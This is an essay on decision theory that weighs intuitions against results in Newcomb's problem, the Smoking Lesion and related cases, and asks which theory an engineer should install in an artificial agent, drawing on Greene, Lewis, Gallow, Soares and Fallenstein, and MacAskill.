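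Whether the specialists' majority supports CDT, and how strongly, depends on how independent and reliable their answers are. Suppose that 40 specialists answer independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. If 30 of them two-box and 10 one-box, someone who began undecided should put the odds on two-boxing at 1.5 to the power of 20, or more than 3,000 to 1. But real specialists read the same papers and teach one another, so their answers are far from independent, and nobody can establish that each is right 60% of the time.

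*Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* suggests how much a person's community can influence their answer. Philosophical training is correlated with two-boxing, while almost all the Less Wrong posts about decision theory had argued for one-boxing or assumed it. Training may help people see that two-boxing is right, or it may just expose them to more two-boxers. Researchers could learn more by questioning students before and after a course that gave both sides equal time.

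A specialist's answer to Newcomb's problem often follows from the theory she already accepts, so it gives that theory no additional support. This difficulty does not arise for people who have never studied decision theory, but someone has to explain the case to them, and Greene and colleagues' two experiments suggest that the explanation can influence their answers.

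## Judging decision theories by their results

If explaining Newcomb's problem differently can change people's answers, it may be better to stop collecting answers and ask how well agents do when they follow each theory. Quine suggested judging norms of reasoning in much this way, so the approach should appeal to critics who reject intuitions as evidence.

### Reasoning as engineering

Critics had complained that Quine's account of knowledge describes how people form beliefs but not how they ought to. In a 1986 reply to the philosopher Morton White, he answered that normative epistemology is "a branch of engineering" (quoted at length in Wrenn 2006, *Epistemology as Engineering?*). He calls it "the technology of truth-seeking" or, more cautiously, of prediction. Like any technology, it draws on whatever findings are useful: mathematics against the gambler's fallacy, psychology against wishful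 thinking, and physics and neurology against the testimony of people who claim occult powers.

Suppose a gambler bets on a number because it has not come up for a while. A Quinean can object that anyone who wants to predict a fair wheel should ignore how long a number has been absent, but she can't object just that his rule seems wrong. Once she has named the aim, the rest of her objection is a factual claim, which people can check by recording spins. As Quine put it, the normative "becomes descriptive when the terminal parameter is expressed", and the terminal parameter here is the aim of predicting the wheel.

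Wrenn gives an example from neuroscience. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in the brain, but researchers use it to draw conclusions about information processing, which is electrical. In 2001 Logothetis and colleagues reported measuring blood flow and electrical activity at the same time. Blood flow was correlated with the signals that a brain area received and with its internal processing, but not with the signals it sent out. So researchers should use fMRI to find areas that are receiving or processing signals, but not to find areas that are sending them. This advice about how to form beliefs is based on observation.

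Philosophers call norms of this kind hypothetical imperatives, because they apply only to people who have the relevant aim.

### Where the aim comes from

Wrenn distinguishes seven versions of the complaint against Quine and thinks the comparison with engineering answers four of them. The comparison shows that a scientific theory can have normative consequences, including evaluations and prescriptions, and that these can be relative to an aim. It does not show that relative norms are enough. Some critics want norms that bind people regardless of their aims, and engineers do not supply any. Others accept relative norms but want to know whether the aims are worth having. Taking heroin with friends may be the best way to enjoy heroin, but that gives most people no reason to do it. Quine seems to assume that epistemology needs only hypothetical norms, and Wrenn complains that Quine's only reason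 for this is that science cannot provide any others.

Naturalists have suggested several sources for the aim. Nuhlíček (2022), in *Instrumental Normativity of Naturalized Epistemology*, reports that Alvin Goldman wants philosophers to identify the aims of inquiry and scientists to find the means, which gives philosophy some of the independence that Quine denied it. Stephen Stich allows the aims to vary with what people value, so someone might judge a way of thinking by whether it makes her happy. Hilary Kornblith looks for what people with different aims have in common. Everyone wants something, and not every way of forming beliefs will help them get it. Nuhlíček develops this proposal by identifying truth with whatever makes ways of forming beliefs succeed. Hookway, in *Naturalism and Rationality*, asks whether epistemologists must evaluate ends as well as means.

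Houkes (2002) makes a different objection in *Normativity in Quine's Naturalism*. He argues that neither of two ways of developing the appeal to technology fits the rest of Quine's philosophy, especially Quine's elimination of intentionality, the property beliefs and desires have of being about something. Engineering involves intentionality because a bridge is good or bad for someone's purpose, and a purpose is about something, such as getting lorries across a river. If a strict science has no place for such states, it can't easily describe what engineers do. Decision theory would face the same difficulty, since it concerns what agents should choose given what they believe and want. A critic of intuitions can avoid this difficulty by accepting Quine's view of evidence without his view of the mind.

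The question about aims is less pressing for decision theory than for epistemology, because decision theorists take an agent's aims as given. But they disagree about what makes an act a good means to those aims. Wrenn treats this as a purely causal question about how successful someone would be if she used a certain means. A causal decision theorist would agree and add that taking both of Newcomb's boxes is the better means to money. An evidential decision theorist denies that only effects matter. So a theorist who starts by ranking acts by their effects has already sided with causal decision theory.

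### Greene's experimental approach

Greene tries to turn the comparison with engineering into a method for decision theory, in which the theorist invents decision theories as an engineer would and tests how effective they are as a scientist would. A pharmacist testing a drug does not have to decide what counts as a disease. She varies the treatment, keeps other influences constant and observes the results. Similarly, a decision theorist can investigate what brings about good outcomes and leave it to agents or moral philosophers to say which outcomes are good. Greene calls a theory "success-first" if its justification is that its followers tend to do well.

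In *Rationality and Success* (2013), Greene proposes to begin with the practical consequences of a theory of rationality. He says theorists normally begin with axioms, or intuitive limits on what the axioms could be, and consider the consequences later. If the axioms imply that rational agents will often do worse than irrational ones, these theorists accept that as unavoidable. Greene thinks his approach makes rationality something real that does not depend on anyone's judgement, because it supports the prediction that rational people will tend to be more successful, once we allow for differences in how accurate people's beliefs are.

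His model is the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner in another room gave the same answer. Standard game theory gives no reason to favour either answer, so players who follow it pick at random and match half the time. Real people do better, because a large majority say heads. If 85% say heads, for example, two players match with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%. Schelling concluded that naming the more obvious answer is a rational rule because it works, whether or not anybody can derive it from axioms. Everyone agrees on what counts as success in this game and researchers can observe it, whereas success in Newcomb's problem is harder to agree on and harder to observe.

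Greene's experiments on decision theories are thought experiments with three steps. The theorist first describes what the agent believes, in as much detail as the decision requires. In Nozick's original story, for instance, the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor. The agent could be wrong, because the predictor might be a fraud, so it does not follow that people who take one box get rich.

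In the second step, the theorist constructs a version of the case in which the agent's beliefs are accurate. Greene calls this an idealised experimental resolution. If the agent is 99% sure that the predictor is right about her, the predictor in this version is right 99% of the time. The theorist does this because a theory isn't at fault for an agent's false beliefs, just as a flu treatment isn't at fault for failing to cure patients who only think they have flu. She also assumes that agents have unlimited time and computing power, unless she wants to know how theories perform without them. In that case, she could specify the agent's abilities, a time limit and a set of problems, and compare the theories' weighted average results.

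Finally, Greene deduces how agents do on average in the constructed case. She thinks decision theorists have been doing this all along, since anyone who says that one-boxers tend to be richer is assuming that the predictor really is reliable.

None of these three steps involves observation. The averages follow mathematically from the description of the case. A Quinean may be glad that the averages do not depend on what seems rational, but they are not the sensory evidence that Quine had in mind.

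### Testing acts and testing theories

The theorist still has to decide whether to hold the prediction fixed and vary the act, or to vary the decision theory that the agent follows and let the prediction change with it. Greene believes that the dispute over Newcomb's problem comes from this choice, not from a disagreement about how to calculate expected utility.

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing does better by $1,000 if we vary only the act, because the contents of the closed box stay the same. If we vary the theory instead, one-boxing does better, because people who adopt a theory that recommends it before the predictor examines them will usually find the million, and those whose theory recommends two-boxing usually won't.

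An evidential decision theorist would run a different experiment on acts. She would let the prediction vary with the act, because the act is evidence about the prediction, and record the average return for each choice. This measures a correlation rather than an effect, but she does not think rational choice depends on effects.

Three cases show how much depends on the design. The amounts below use the payoffs given earlier and a predictor who is right 99% of the time:

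| Case | Acts compared by their effects | Acts compared as evidence | Decision theories compared by their effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic Newcomb | Two-boxing is better by $1,000 | One-boxing is better, with $990,000 against $11,000 | One-boxing is better, with $990,000 against $11,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb | Two-boxing is better by $1,000 | Two-boxing is better by $1,000 | One-boxing is better, with $990,000 against $11,000 |
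| Smoking Lesion | Smoking is better by $1,000 | Refraining is better, unless the tickle defence succeeds | Smoking is better by $1,000 |

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper described, the agent learns whether the million is there before she chooses. Her act can then give her no further evidence about the money, so both EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes. Predictors will expect followers of either theory to do this, and will usually leave the million out. People who would leave the $1,000 behind usually find the million and take it. Greene reports that Frank Arntzenius calls leaving the $1,000 "insane", but Greene sees nothing strange about it as long as one is comparing theories rather than acts.

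The figures for this case assume an agent who takes one box whatever she sees. Suppose another agent takes one box if it contains the million and both boxes if it doesn't. She will take one box if the predictor expects that and fills it, and both if he expects that and leaves it empty. Since either prediction would come true, we cannot infer from his reliability which one he will make, and we need to know more about how he works to calculate her average winnings.

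In the Smoking Lesion, Susan believes that neither her choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion. Greene therefore constructs a case in which an independent process gives the lesion to a certain share of people. If that share is 20%, and cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it, then 20.6% of any group get cancer, whichever theory the group follows. With health worth $1,000,000 and smoking worth $1,000, followers of a theory that recommends refraining average $794,000, and followers of one that recommends smoking average $795,000. Greene says this result is a better explanation of why Susan should smoke than the fact that smoking is more intuitive.

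An evidential theorist would not accept Greene's version of the case. She could also make Susan's beliefs accurate by imagining a population in which, as Susan believes, smokers get cancer much more often than other people. In that population, people who refrain from smoking are much better off on average. Greene must say that this difference is irrelevant because refraining does not produce it. That is reasonable, but it is the causal theorist's principle, not a result of the experiment.

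### Rewards for following a theory

Any theory would do badly if a demon killed everyone who followed it. Greene excludes such cases with a rule he calls theory-extensionality. The conditions for a reward or punishment may refer to what an agent does, or to what somebody predicts she will do, but not essentially to the decision theory she uses. Judging a theory by cases that break this rule would be like calling a flu treatment ineffective because somebody had poisoned all the patients who received it and none of those who received the placebo.

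Newcomb's problem satisfies this rule. The predictor fills the box for anyone he expects to take only that box, whether she follows EDT or FDT or just dislikes carrying two boxes. Greene therefore denies that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. If CDT is correct, the predictor rewards an irrational act, but he does so because it is one-boxing.

The rule would allow a benefactor who gives $2 million to everyone he predicts would two-box in Newcomb's problem, because he rewards people for what they would do, not for their theory. In a world with both him and the original predictor, two-boxers end up richer. A flexible enough theory could recommend two-boxing in worlds with such a benefactor and one-boxing elsewhere. But a theory can still do well or badly because of rewards for choices in some other problem, so the theorist has to specify which problems an agent faces before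 comparing results. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every suitable case, and he claims only that the rational act is the one recommended by whichever theory does best in the case at hand.

### Theories designed to succeed

Philosophers have proposed several theories that would let agents benefit from being predictable. Greene tests these theories by asking whether their followers would take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the Smoking Lesion.

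David Gauthier proposed in the 1980s that an agent should carry out a plan if adopting it would once have maximised her expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, the best plan is to take one box if she adopts it before the prediction, but to take both if she adopts it afterwards. The proposal gives no definite advice because it does not specify how far back to look.

Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" acts on resolutions she has actually made. If she heard about the predictor in advance and resolved to take one box, she takes one box. But in the usual version of Newcomb's problem nobody warns her, so she has made no resolution and takes both boxes.

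Christopher Meacham's theory, which does not require a warning, tells an agent to follow the complete strategy she would have chosen from her initial beliefs, before she had any evidence. Greene argues that the theory recommends smoking only if the agent compares strategies by their effects. She must then consider whether she is living before or after the prediction, since a strategy can influence only a prediction that hasn't been made yet. If the predictor is almost perfect, one-boxing is the better strategy only if the probability that she is living before the prediction is above 0.1%, because one-boxing gains $999,000 if she is and loses $1,000 if she isn't. Greene doubts that someone with no evidence could have a definite probability for where she is in time.

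In his dissertation, Greene proposed that agents should follow the plan that would have been best at the beginning, a rule he called inceptive maximisation. By 2018 he thought functional decision theory might solve the problem with Meacham's theory, because it does not refer to causation or time.

But Greene and the defenders of FDT disagree about when the experiment should start. Suppose the predictor filled the boxes before the agent was born, using her parents' genes. Adopting a decision theory cannot affect that prediction, so Greene says that comparing the results would no longer measure the effects of the agent's theory. It might instead measure the effects of whatever produced her. FDT still recommends one-boxing if the predictor modelled her way of deciding, and people who one-box still tend to be richer. We cannot tell from average winnings alone whether these people are more rational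 or just had parents whose genes led the predictor to expect one-boxing.

### The reply to "why ain'cha rich?"

The most familiar argument from results is a taunt that one-boxers direct at causal decision theorists: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? Lewis answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that he never had a choice about whether to have a million, because it was either already there or not when he came to choose. Lewis argued that two-boxers usually find no million because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

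Lewis did not claim that this answer should convince his opponents. He tried to show that everyone must accept that a good predictor can arrange for irrational people to get rich, but he concluded that his opponents need not accept this. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave a million only for someone he expects to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. This story contradicts itself however EDT ranks the choices. If one-boxing is the irrational choice, then taking one box is excellent evidence that the million is there, so EDT recommends it and it is not irrational after all. The same reasoning applies if two-boxing is the irrational choice. If EDT ranks the two choices equally, the predictor leaves nothing, but then two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so the choices are not equal.

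A follower of EDT can therefore deny that an irrational choice could predictably be more profitable. Lewis could consistently say that riches prove nothing in Newcomb's problem, and his opponents could consistently disagree, which he called a standoff. *Richness and rationality* (2018) agrees that the argument ends in deadlock, and argues that a later version by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden does not break it.

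The transparent problem is more awkward for evidential theorists. Someone who follows EDT knows before looking that people who leave the $1,000 behind tend to become millionaires, but she takes both boxes once she has looked. *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) discusses this in a dialogue between Erica, who one-boxes in the classic problem, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Fred has played the transparent version, seen the million and left the $1,000 behind. Erica thinks he was foolish, although he got far more than she did when she played and found an empty box. She says the comparison is unfair because Fred had different evidence and so faced a different choice.

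Chloe thinks that comparing her own winnings with Erica's is unfair too, because Erica usually has more money in front of her. Gallow attributes this reply to Lewis and to James Joyce. In his story the predictor is right 90% of the time, so the million is there in 90% of the rounds that a one-boxer plays and in 10% of those that a two-boxer plays. The average winnings are:

| | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
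|---|---|---|
| Million present in 90% of rounds | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Million present in 10% of rounds | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Erica and Chloe both accept every figure in the table. Erica compares her own $900,000 with Chloe's $101,000. Chloe wants to compare what each choice would earn from the same opportunities, and within either row, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more.

Equal opportunities are difficult to define in general. Gallow describes a game in which the predictor hides $100 behind whichever of two doors he expects the player not to choose, and is right 80% of the time. A player who chooses the black door averages $20, but the white door would have paid $80 in the same rounds. The reverse is true if she chooses white. Chloe's first proposal therefore implies that both choices are irrational.

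Chloe next suggests that a player should choose each door half the time. She reasons that the money will then be behind each door half the time, so the player will average $50. Erica points out that the predictor may be able to predict which door the player chooses each time. If so, the player still finds the money only 20% of the time and averages $20. Chloe eventually concludes that rational people are the ones who create wealth in the long run, not the ones who end up with the most.

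That is a coherent view of how rationality relates to success, and it allows a two-boxer to be rational and poor. A success-first theorist has to show that it is wrong, and cannot do so just by repeating that the two-boxer is poor.

### What the comparison takes for granted

Greene gives a reason for comparing theories instead of acts. Weak muscles, false beliefs and bad luck can stop an agent from getting what she wants, but he finds it odd to count her rationality as another obstacle. If two agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, he thinks the one who tends to do better is more rational.

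This thought is appealing, but it is itself an intuition about a principle. A causal theorist can reply that being paid to believe the Earth is flat would give people a reason to acquire the belief if they could, but would not make the belief reasonable. She could say the same about a disposition to one-box. Greene can answer that decisions, unlike beliefs, are meant to get us what we want. The causal theorist agrees, and thinks that an agent standing in front of the boxes gets more of what she wants by taking both.

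Greene also says that two of the biggest obstacles to the evidential version of his experiments are the intuition that rational choice depends on causal properties and the concern that an evidential theorist might have to tell Susan not to smoke. So although he presents his account of Susan's case as an alternative to relying on intuition, intuitions help to explain why he runs the causal experiment and not the evidential one.

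The theorist also has to choose a measure of success. Greene uses the average. In the first Allais choice, the gamble pays $1.39 million on average and the safe option pays $1 million, yet many people prefer the safe option, and the higher average gives them no reason to change their minds. Measuring utility instead of money can account for this preference in people who value each extra million less than the last. But someone may also prefer the safe option because she thinks the worst result deserves special weight when she can choose only once. She denies that average utility is the right measure, so ranking theories by their averages assumes an answer to the dispute between Allais and Savage.

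We also can't judge a decision theory by its results until we have decided what counts as an option. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* gives the example of a person who has fallen off the Empire State Building and is passing the fifth floor. "Floating Decision Theory" tells her to float gently to the ground, which would have an excellent result if she could do it, but she can't. A causal theorist might similarly object that an agent can't change a past prediction by one-boxing. Defenders of functional decision theory would reply that the agent is able to one-box, unlike the falling person, who is unable to float, and that they are not asking the agent to change the past. Settling this disagreement would require an account of which options an agent has, and the results don't provide one.

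Greene's method is still useful despite these assumptions. Theorists who use it have to state what they are holding fixed and what they are measuring, which can show that two people who seem to disagree about a case are answering different questions. The method can also reveal bad outcomes that are easy to overlook, such as the extra deaths in Death in Damascus among people who refuse the $1 coin.

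### Winning isn't enough

The idea that rationality should lead to success became a slogan on the forum Less Wrong, whose wiki has a page called *Rationality is systematized winning*. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that the idea gives very little guidance. They examine four things that people might mean by "winning".

Judging a decision theory by its results could mean checking whether it avoids strategies that are certain to leave an agent worse off than some alternative would have. Nearly everyone wants to avoid such strategies, but very different ways of thinking can do so. Suppose an investor has so little evidence about a project that she refuses to give its success a single probability and considers anything between 20% and 70% reasonable. She can still avoid certain losses if she carefully rules out bad plans and then chooses among the rest. Someone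 who uses exact probabilities can also avoid them, whether he puts the chance of success at 25% or 65%. All of these people can pass the test, although they may invest very differently.

"Winning" could also mean doing as well as possible in the long run. Mathematical results show that a learner who keeps trying different strategies, and favours those that have worked, will eventually do about as well as the best of them. But these results assume that she can observe how well she did and can always try again. Clifton and DiGiovanni work on the risks of advanced AI, where a strategy might lead to a catastrophe that nobody can undo. Long-run results don't help an agent who gets only one attempt, as is usually the case in Newcomb's problem too.

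A third possibility is to use whatever has worked in the past. Going with one's gut is often a good way to judge people but a poor way to pick shares, so a good record in one area does not justify a method in every other. We need some reason to think that whatever made the method work before will do so again. We could look at how often our past beliefs about this were right, but then we would need a reason to trust that record too. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we eventually have to rely on principles we accept for other reasons, such as preferring simpler explanations. Past success cannot be our reason for choosing that principle over one of preferring simpler explanations until tomorrow and complicated ones afterwards, because both have worked equally well so far.

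People sometimes say that a theory wins when they mean that it recommends what already seemed right to them. Someone might treat the claim that one-boxers win as an objective measurement, but a two-boxer would measure winning by what the agent gains from the same boxes. Clifton and DiGiovanni think that anyone who cares about consequences should not count agreement with prior opinions about behaviour as success.

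Their argument does not make results irrelevant. The gambler who waits for his number would lose nothing by giving up his rule, and anyone can check this by recording spins. Students who followed a theory that advised against studying, on the grounds that they will either pass or fail anyway, would also get bad results that the theory's defenders could not explain away. In both cases, people who disagree about almost everything else in decision theory would accept the same records as a fair test. One-boxers and two-boxers have no such test, because they can agree on every payment the predictor makes and still disagree about which payments to compare.

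## Choosing a decision theory for an artificial agent

An engineer is writing the program for an artificial agent that will face Newcomb's problem. When she has finished, a predictor will inspect the program, predict the agent's choice with 99% accuracy and fill the boxes accordingly. She keeps whatever the agent wins. With the usual amounts in the boxes, an agent that takes one box will earn her $979,000 more on average than an agent that takes both.

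The engineer should write the one-boxing program, and she can think so without giving up causal decision theory (CDT). She is choosing before the prediction is made, like a follower of CDT who commits to one-boxing early enough, so her choice influences what goes into the closed box. EDT and FDT give her the same advice. Engineers who disagree about what a rational agent would do in front of the boxes could therefore still write the same code.

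*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes an artificial agent that has become rich by trading shares. A researcher who can predict the agent from its source code has designed a computer virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, causal decision theory (CDT) recommends paying, because $100 million is less than $150 million. But CDT recommends building agents that refuse to pay, because the researcher would predict their refusal and not release the virus.

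If engineers can agree on all this, it is hard to see what an intuition about the rational act could still decide for them.

### Where engineers still disagree

The agreement depends on when the prediction happens. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that the policy CDT recommends in advance depends on how early one chooses it and on how the predictor works.

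An engineer may write the agent's program too late to influence the prediction. Suppose the predictor has studied her earlier work and has already filled the boxes according to the program he expects her to write. She then faces Newcomb's problem herself, choosing between two programs instead of between one box and two. Under CDT, she should now write the two-boxing program, which will earn $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. Under EDT, she should write the one-boxing program, and the same holds under FDT if the predictor modelled her way of deciding.

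Engineers can also disagree when several of them are at work. Suppose two firms each build an agent to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the other's. Each agent earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and the other agent earns nothing. An engineer who programmed both agents would make them cooperate. But if the agents are programmed by two engineers with the same training, who expect to reason alike but cannot influence each other, the engineers face the original dilemma, and CDT recommends that each write a defector.

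Soares and Fallenstein argue that letting a CDT agent improve its own program would fix only part of the problem. Suppose somebody will copy the agent at noon, and it will play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy in the afternoon. In the morning, CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will earn 2 instead of 1. In the afternoon, CDT recommends against the rewrite, because changing one copy has no effect on the other. An agent that improves itself by CDT's standards will therefore respond well to predictions based on its new program, but not to predictions based on its old one.

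In a version of the story that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code by the time the agent can rewrite itself. The agent reasons that promising to refuse can't change what the researcher reads in the old code, so it doesn't promise. If it were certain that blackmail was coming, it would pay up to $49 million to stop anyone from making it refuse. An engineer who accepts CDT can prevent this by programming the agent to refuse before anyone copies the code. She would be making a mistake, by her own standards, if she installed CDT and relied on the agent to correct the problem.

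### Criterion of rightness and decision procedure

Philosophers often distinguish a criterion of rightness, which specifies what makes a choice rational, from a decision procedure, which is the method an agent uses to choose. They usually treat causal decision theory (CDT) as a criterion, on which a choice is rational only if no alternative has better expected effects. Someone who accepts this criterion can consistently say that it is rational to build an agent that will behave irrationally, because the engineer and the agent make separate choices and only the engineer's influences the prediction of what the agent will do.

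Moral philosophers have long accepted that the criterion of right action can differ from the method people should use to decide how to act. Many utilitarians think that the right act is the one with the best consequences, but that people who tried to calculate the consequences of everything they did would do more harm than people who keep promises out of habit. A criterion is called self-effacing if, by its own standard, people should not try to follow it directly, and most moral philosophers do not think this refutes it.

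If this is right, the long dispute about Newcomb's problem has little bearing on how to build artificial agents. Intuitions about what to choose in particular cases may be evidence about which criterion of rational choice is correct, but engineers need a decision procedure, and the rival criteria mostly recommend the same one.

Some researchers who work on AI reject this division of labour. They hold that the same standards determine whether a decision is good in a machine and in a brain. People and calculators add by different methods, but the same rules of arithmetic apply to both. An engineer who writes a program for later use is also doing much the same thing as a person who resolves now how she will act later. If one-boxing is the right output for the program, these researchers see no reason to call it a mistake in a person. They think the strange recommendations of CDT and EDT show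 that people misunderstand what good decisions are, and that this confusion could affect anything people build. Selecting a theory to install is not their main reason for studying decision theory.

Defenders of the distinction can accept much of this. They can apply a single criterion to brains and machines, and say that an artificial agent that leaves the $1,000 behind is as irrational as a person who does. The remaining dispute is whether a correct criterion could be self-effacing, so that people who follow it would choose to become agents who break it. Two attractive principles conflict in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The first is that a rational choice never makes things definitely worse, which rules out leaving $1,000 that one can see. The second is that a correct criterion is not self-effacing. No criterion can satisfy both, because anyone choosing in advance would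 want to be an agent who leaves the money.

People who find the first principle more compelling tend to favour CDT, and people who find the second more compelling tend to favour FDT. Both sides argue mainly by reporting which principle seems harder to give up. A third response is that no criterion is uniquely correct. Economists have proved that no voting system can meet every condition that seems reasonable, and most people respond by asking which conditions matter for the election they are running, rather than concluding that one system must still be the true one. An engineer can choose a decision theory in the same way, knowing only what the agent is for.

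### The best program for a given machine

Computer scientists had their own reasons for judging programs instead of acts. Calculating the expected utility of every act takes time, and no real machine can finish before the situation changes. A chess program that searched every line to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose a standard that some program can always meet. Let M be a machine, l a program that runs on it, and p(E) the probability that the agent will find itself in environment E. The value of the program is

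V(l) = Σ p(E) × U(l, M, E)

where U(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens when M runs l in E. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher value. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one of these must have the best expected results under tournament rules.

Their model of a mail-sorting machine illustrates how this differs from judging single acts. The machine must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives, which happens at a random moment within ten seconds. It can read addresses with a procedure that takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7, or one that takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5. The slower procedure finishes in time for 30% of letters, so a program that relies on it has a value of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The faster one finishes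 in time for half of them, which gives a value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the engineer should install it even though it is less accurate. The machine will do worse than it could have on letters that allow at least 7 seconds, but this doesn't show that it has the wrong program.

Russell and Subramanian justify their standard by observing that "it is over programs that designers have control". They also treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the engineer's problem, and the agent need not represent it.

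Their definition doesn't settle Newcomb's problem, because their environments respond only to what an agent has already done, while a predictor responds to the program before the agent acts. If we extend the definition so that the environment can read the program, the one-boxing program has the higher value. But this assumes that the predictor reads the code after the engineer has chosen it. If he instead predicted her choice before she made it, we have to decide whether to hold his prediction fixed while comparing programs, and the definition doesn't determine whether we should.

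Engineers also have to supply the probabilities p(E), and they cannot list every environment in advance. Soares and Fallenstein mention an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design an oscillating circuit but instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Capable agents may end up in situations nobody tested, so Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that explains why an agent would decide well there too. Anyone who proposes such a theory has to extend it beyond the cases with known results, and intuitions about principles are likely to influence how they extend it.

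### Results and intuitions in the case for FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer FDT mainly because its followers get more utility. They give two further arguments for leaving the $1,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. First, followers of CDT and EDT would commit themselves to leaving it if they had advance warning. Second, a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what was in the boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a theory could make an agent pay to know less. But they think both arguments get their force from results. If committing in advance or wearing a blindfold were the only way to do well, they would probably endorse it.

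However, they don't always separate results from verdicts. They call it "wildly irrational" for a follower of CDT to refuse the $1 coin in Death in Damascus, and they warn of the "bizarre behavior" of EDT under blackmail and of CDT with a twin. These are intuitions about verdicts, and in the same paper they advise distrusting intuitions that depend on how a case is framed. In each case, an engineer can ask whether the criticism could be restated as a difference in results.

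For EDT and blackmail, it can. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, an agent believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there will be a scandal, and who predicts the agent perfectly, sends a message asking for $100 million. He sends it only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. The agent knows this. Having received the message, a follower of EDT pays, because paying is conclusive evidence that there is no scandal. The average losses are:

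Agent that pays: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

Agent that refuses: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

Paying doesn't prevent any scandals. Even an engineer who accepts EDT would program the agent to refuse to pay, since her choice of program is no evidence about the scandal. The tickle defence doesn't help here, because an agent that followed EDT would still pay even if it knew its own motives perfectly. We can see without relying on intuition that a program that pays is a bad one to install before the message arrives.

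The twin case is less clear. Two agents that both cooperate do better than two that both defect, which is a good reason to install cooperation in both. But Soares and Fallenstein agree that once an agent has been copied, an engineer who can reprogram only one of the two should make that one defect. So calling defection bizarre assumes that the two programs must change together.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite FDT's success in the Smoking Lesion as an advantage over EDT, but later in the paper they call the case badly confused and advise philosophers to abandon it. They object that EDT's advice not to smoke depends on a correlation between smoking and the lesion, which would disappear if everyone followed EDT, because nobody would smoke. This matters to an engineer who makes thousands of copies of one program, because statistics about other agents may not apply to her copies.

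Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use. CDT fails this test because it tells agents to stop following it before they meet a predictor. Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept this consequence. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether we would hide decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter so that she wouldn't learn the correct theory and end up worse off. The question is effective, but a causal theorist can reply, as a utilitarian would, that there may be truths people are better off not thinking about when they choose. Self-endorsement also matters to engineers because an agent that wants to replace its own way of deciding is hard to predict.

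Even an engineer who finds all this convincing cannot simply implement FDT, because no one has solved its largest open problem, how to work out what else depends on the agent's decision function. She could instead program particular dispositions, such as refusing blackmail. Another option, which Cooper and colleagues examine, is to keep CDT and change what the agent believes about itself. If a predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent may be unable to tell whether it is the simulation. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that it is, CDT values one-boxing at $499,500 more than two-boxing, because one-boxing causes the predictor to add $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and costs $1,000 if it isn't.

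Cooper and colleagues extend this to predictors that do not run simulations. They prove that, under certain conditions, CDT permits an agent with suitable beliefs of this kind to follow the policies that are best in advance. The method fails in some cases where a tiny change in the agent's policy abruptly changes the prediction. Where it works, an engineer can get one-boxing from CDT without deciding whether FDT is true.

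### Objections from Schwarz and MacAskill

The philosopher William MacAskill finds it odd to treat FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT. He thinks defenders of FDT are mostly asking which decision procedure is best, whereas CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness. If he is right, a causal theorist can recommend FDT to engineers and still accept CDT. But Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as "the normative principle for action", which sounds like a criterion of rightness, and MacAskill offers a counterexample to FDT understood that way.

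In MacAskill's case, an agent must take one of two boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but the agent can see that Left contains a bomb that will kill it. A predictor put the bomb there because she predicted the agent would take Right. She would have left the box empty if she had predicted Left. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends taking Left, since agents who do so almost never find a bomb. MacAskill thinks this is plainly wrong, because the agent knows it will die if it takes Left and can save itself for $100.

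Suppose the agent is a robot worth $1 million. If an engineer programs it, before the prediction, to take Right, she will lose $100 every time. If she programs it to take Left, she will lose the robot once in a trillion trillion times, an average loss of far less than a cent. So a causal theorist should also program the robot to take Left, though she can still agree with MacAskill that a robot acts irrationally when it reaches for a visible bomb.

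Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) compare the unlucky agent to a gambler who loses a bet with trillion-trillion-to-one odds in his favour and then complains that it was a bad bet. This is a fair defence of choosing the policy in advance, but the agent in front of the bomb can still take the other box, whereas the gambler has nothing left to decide.

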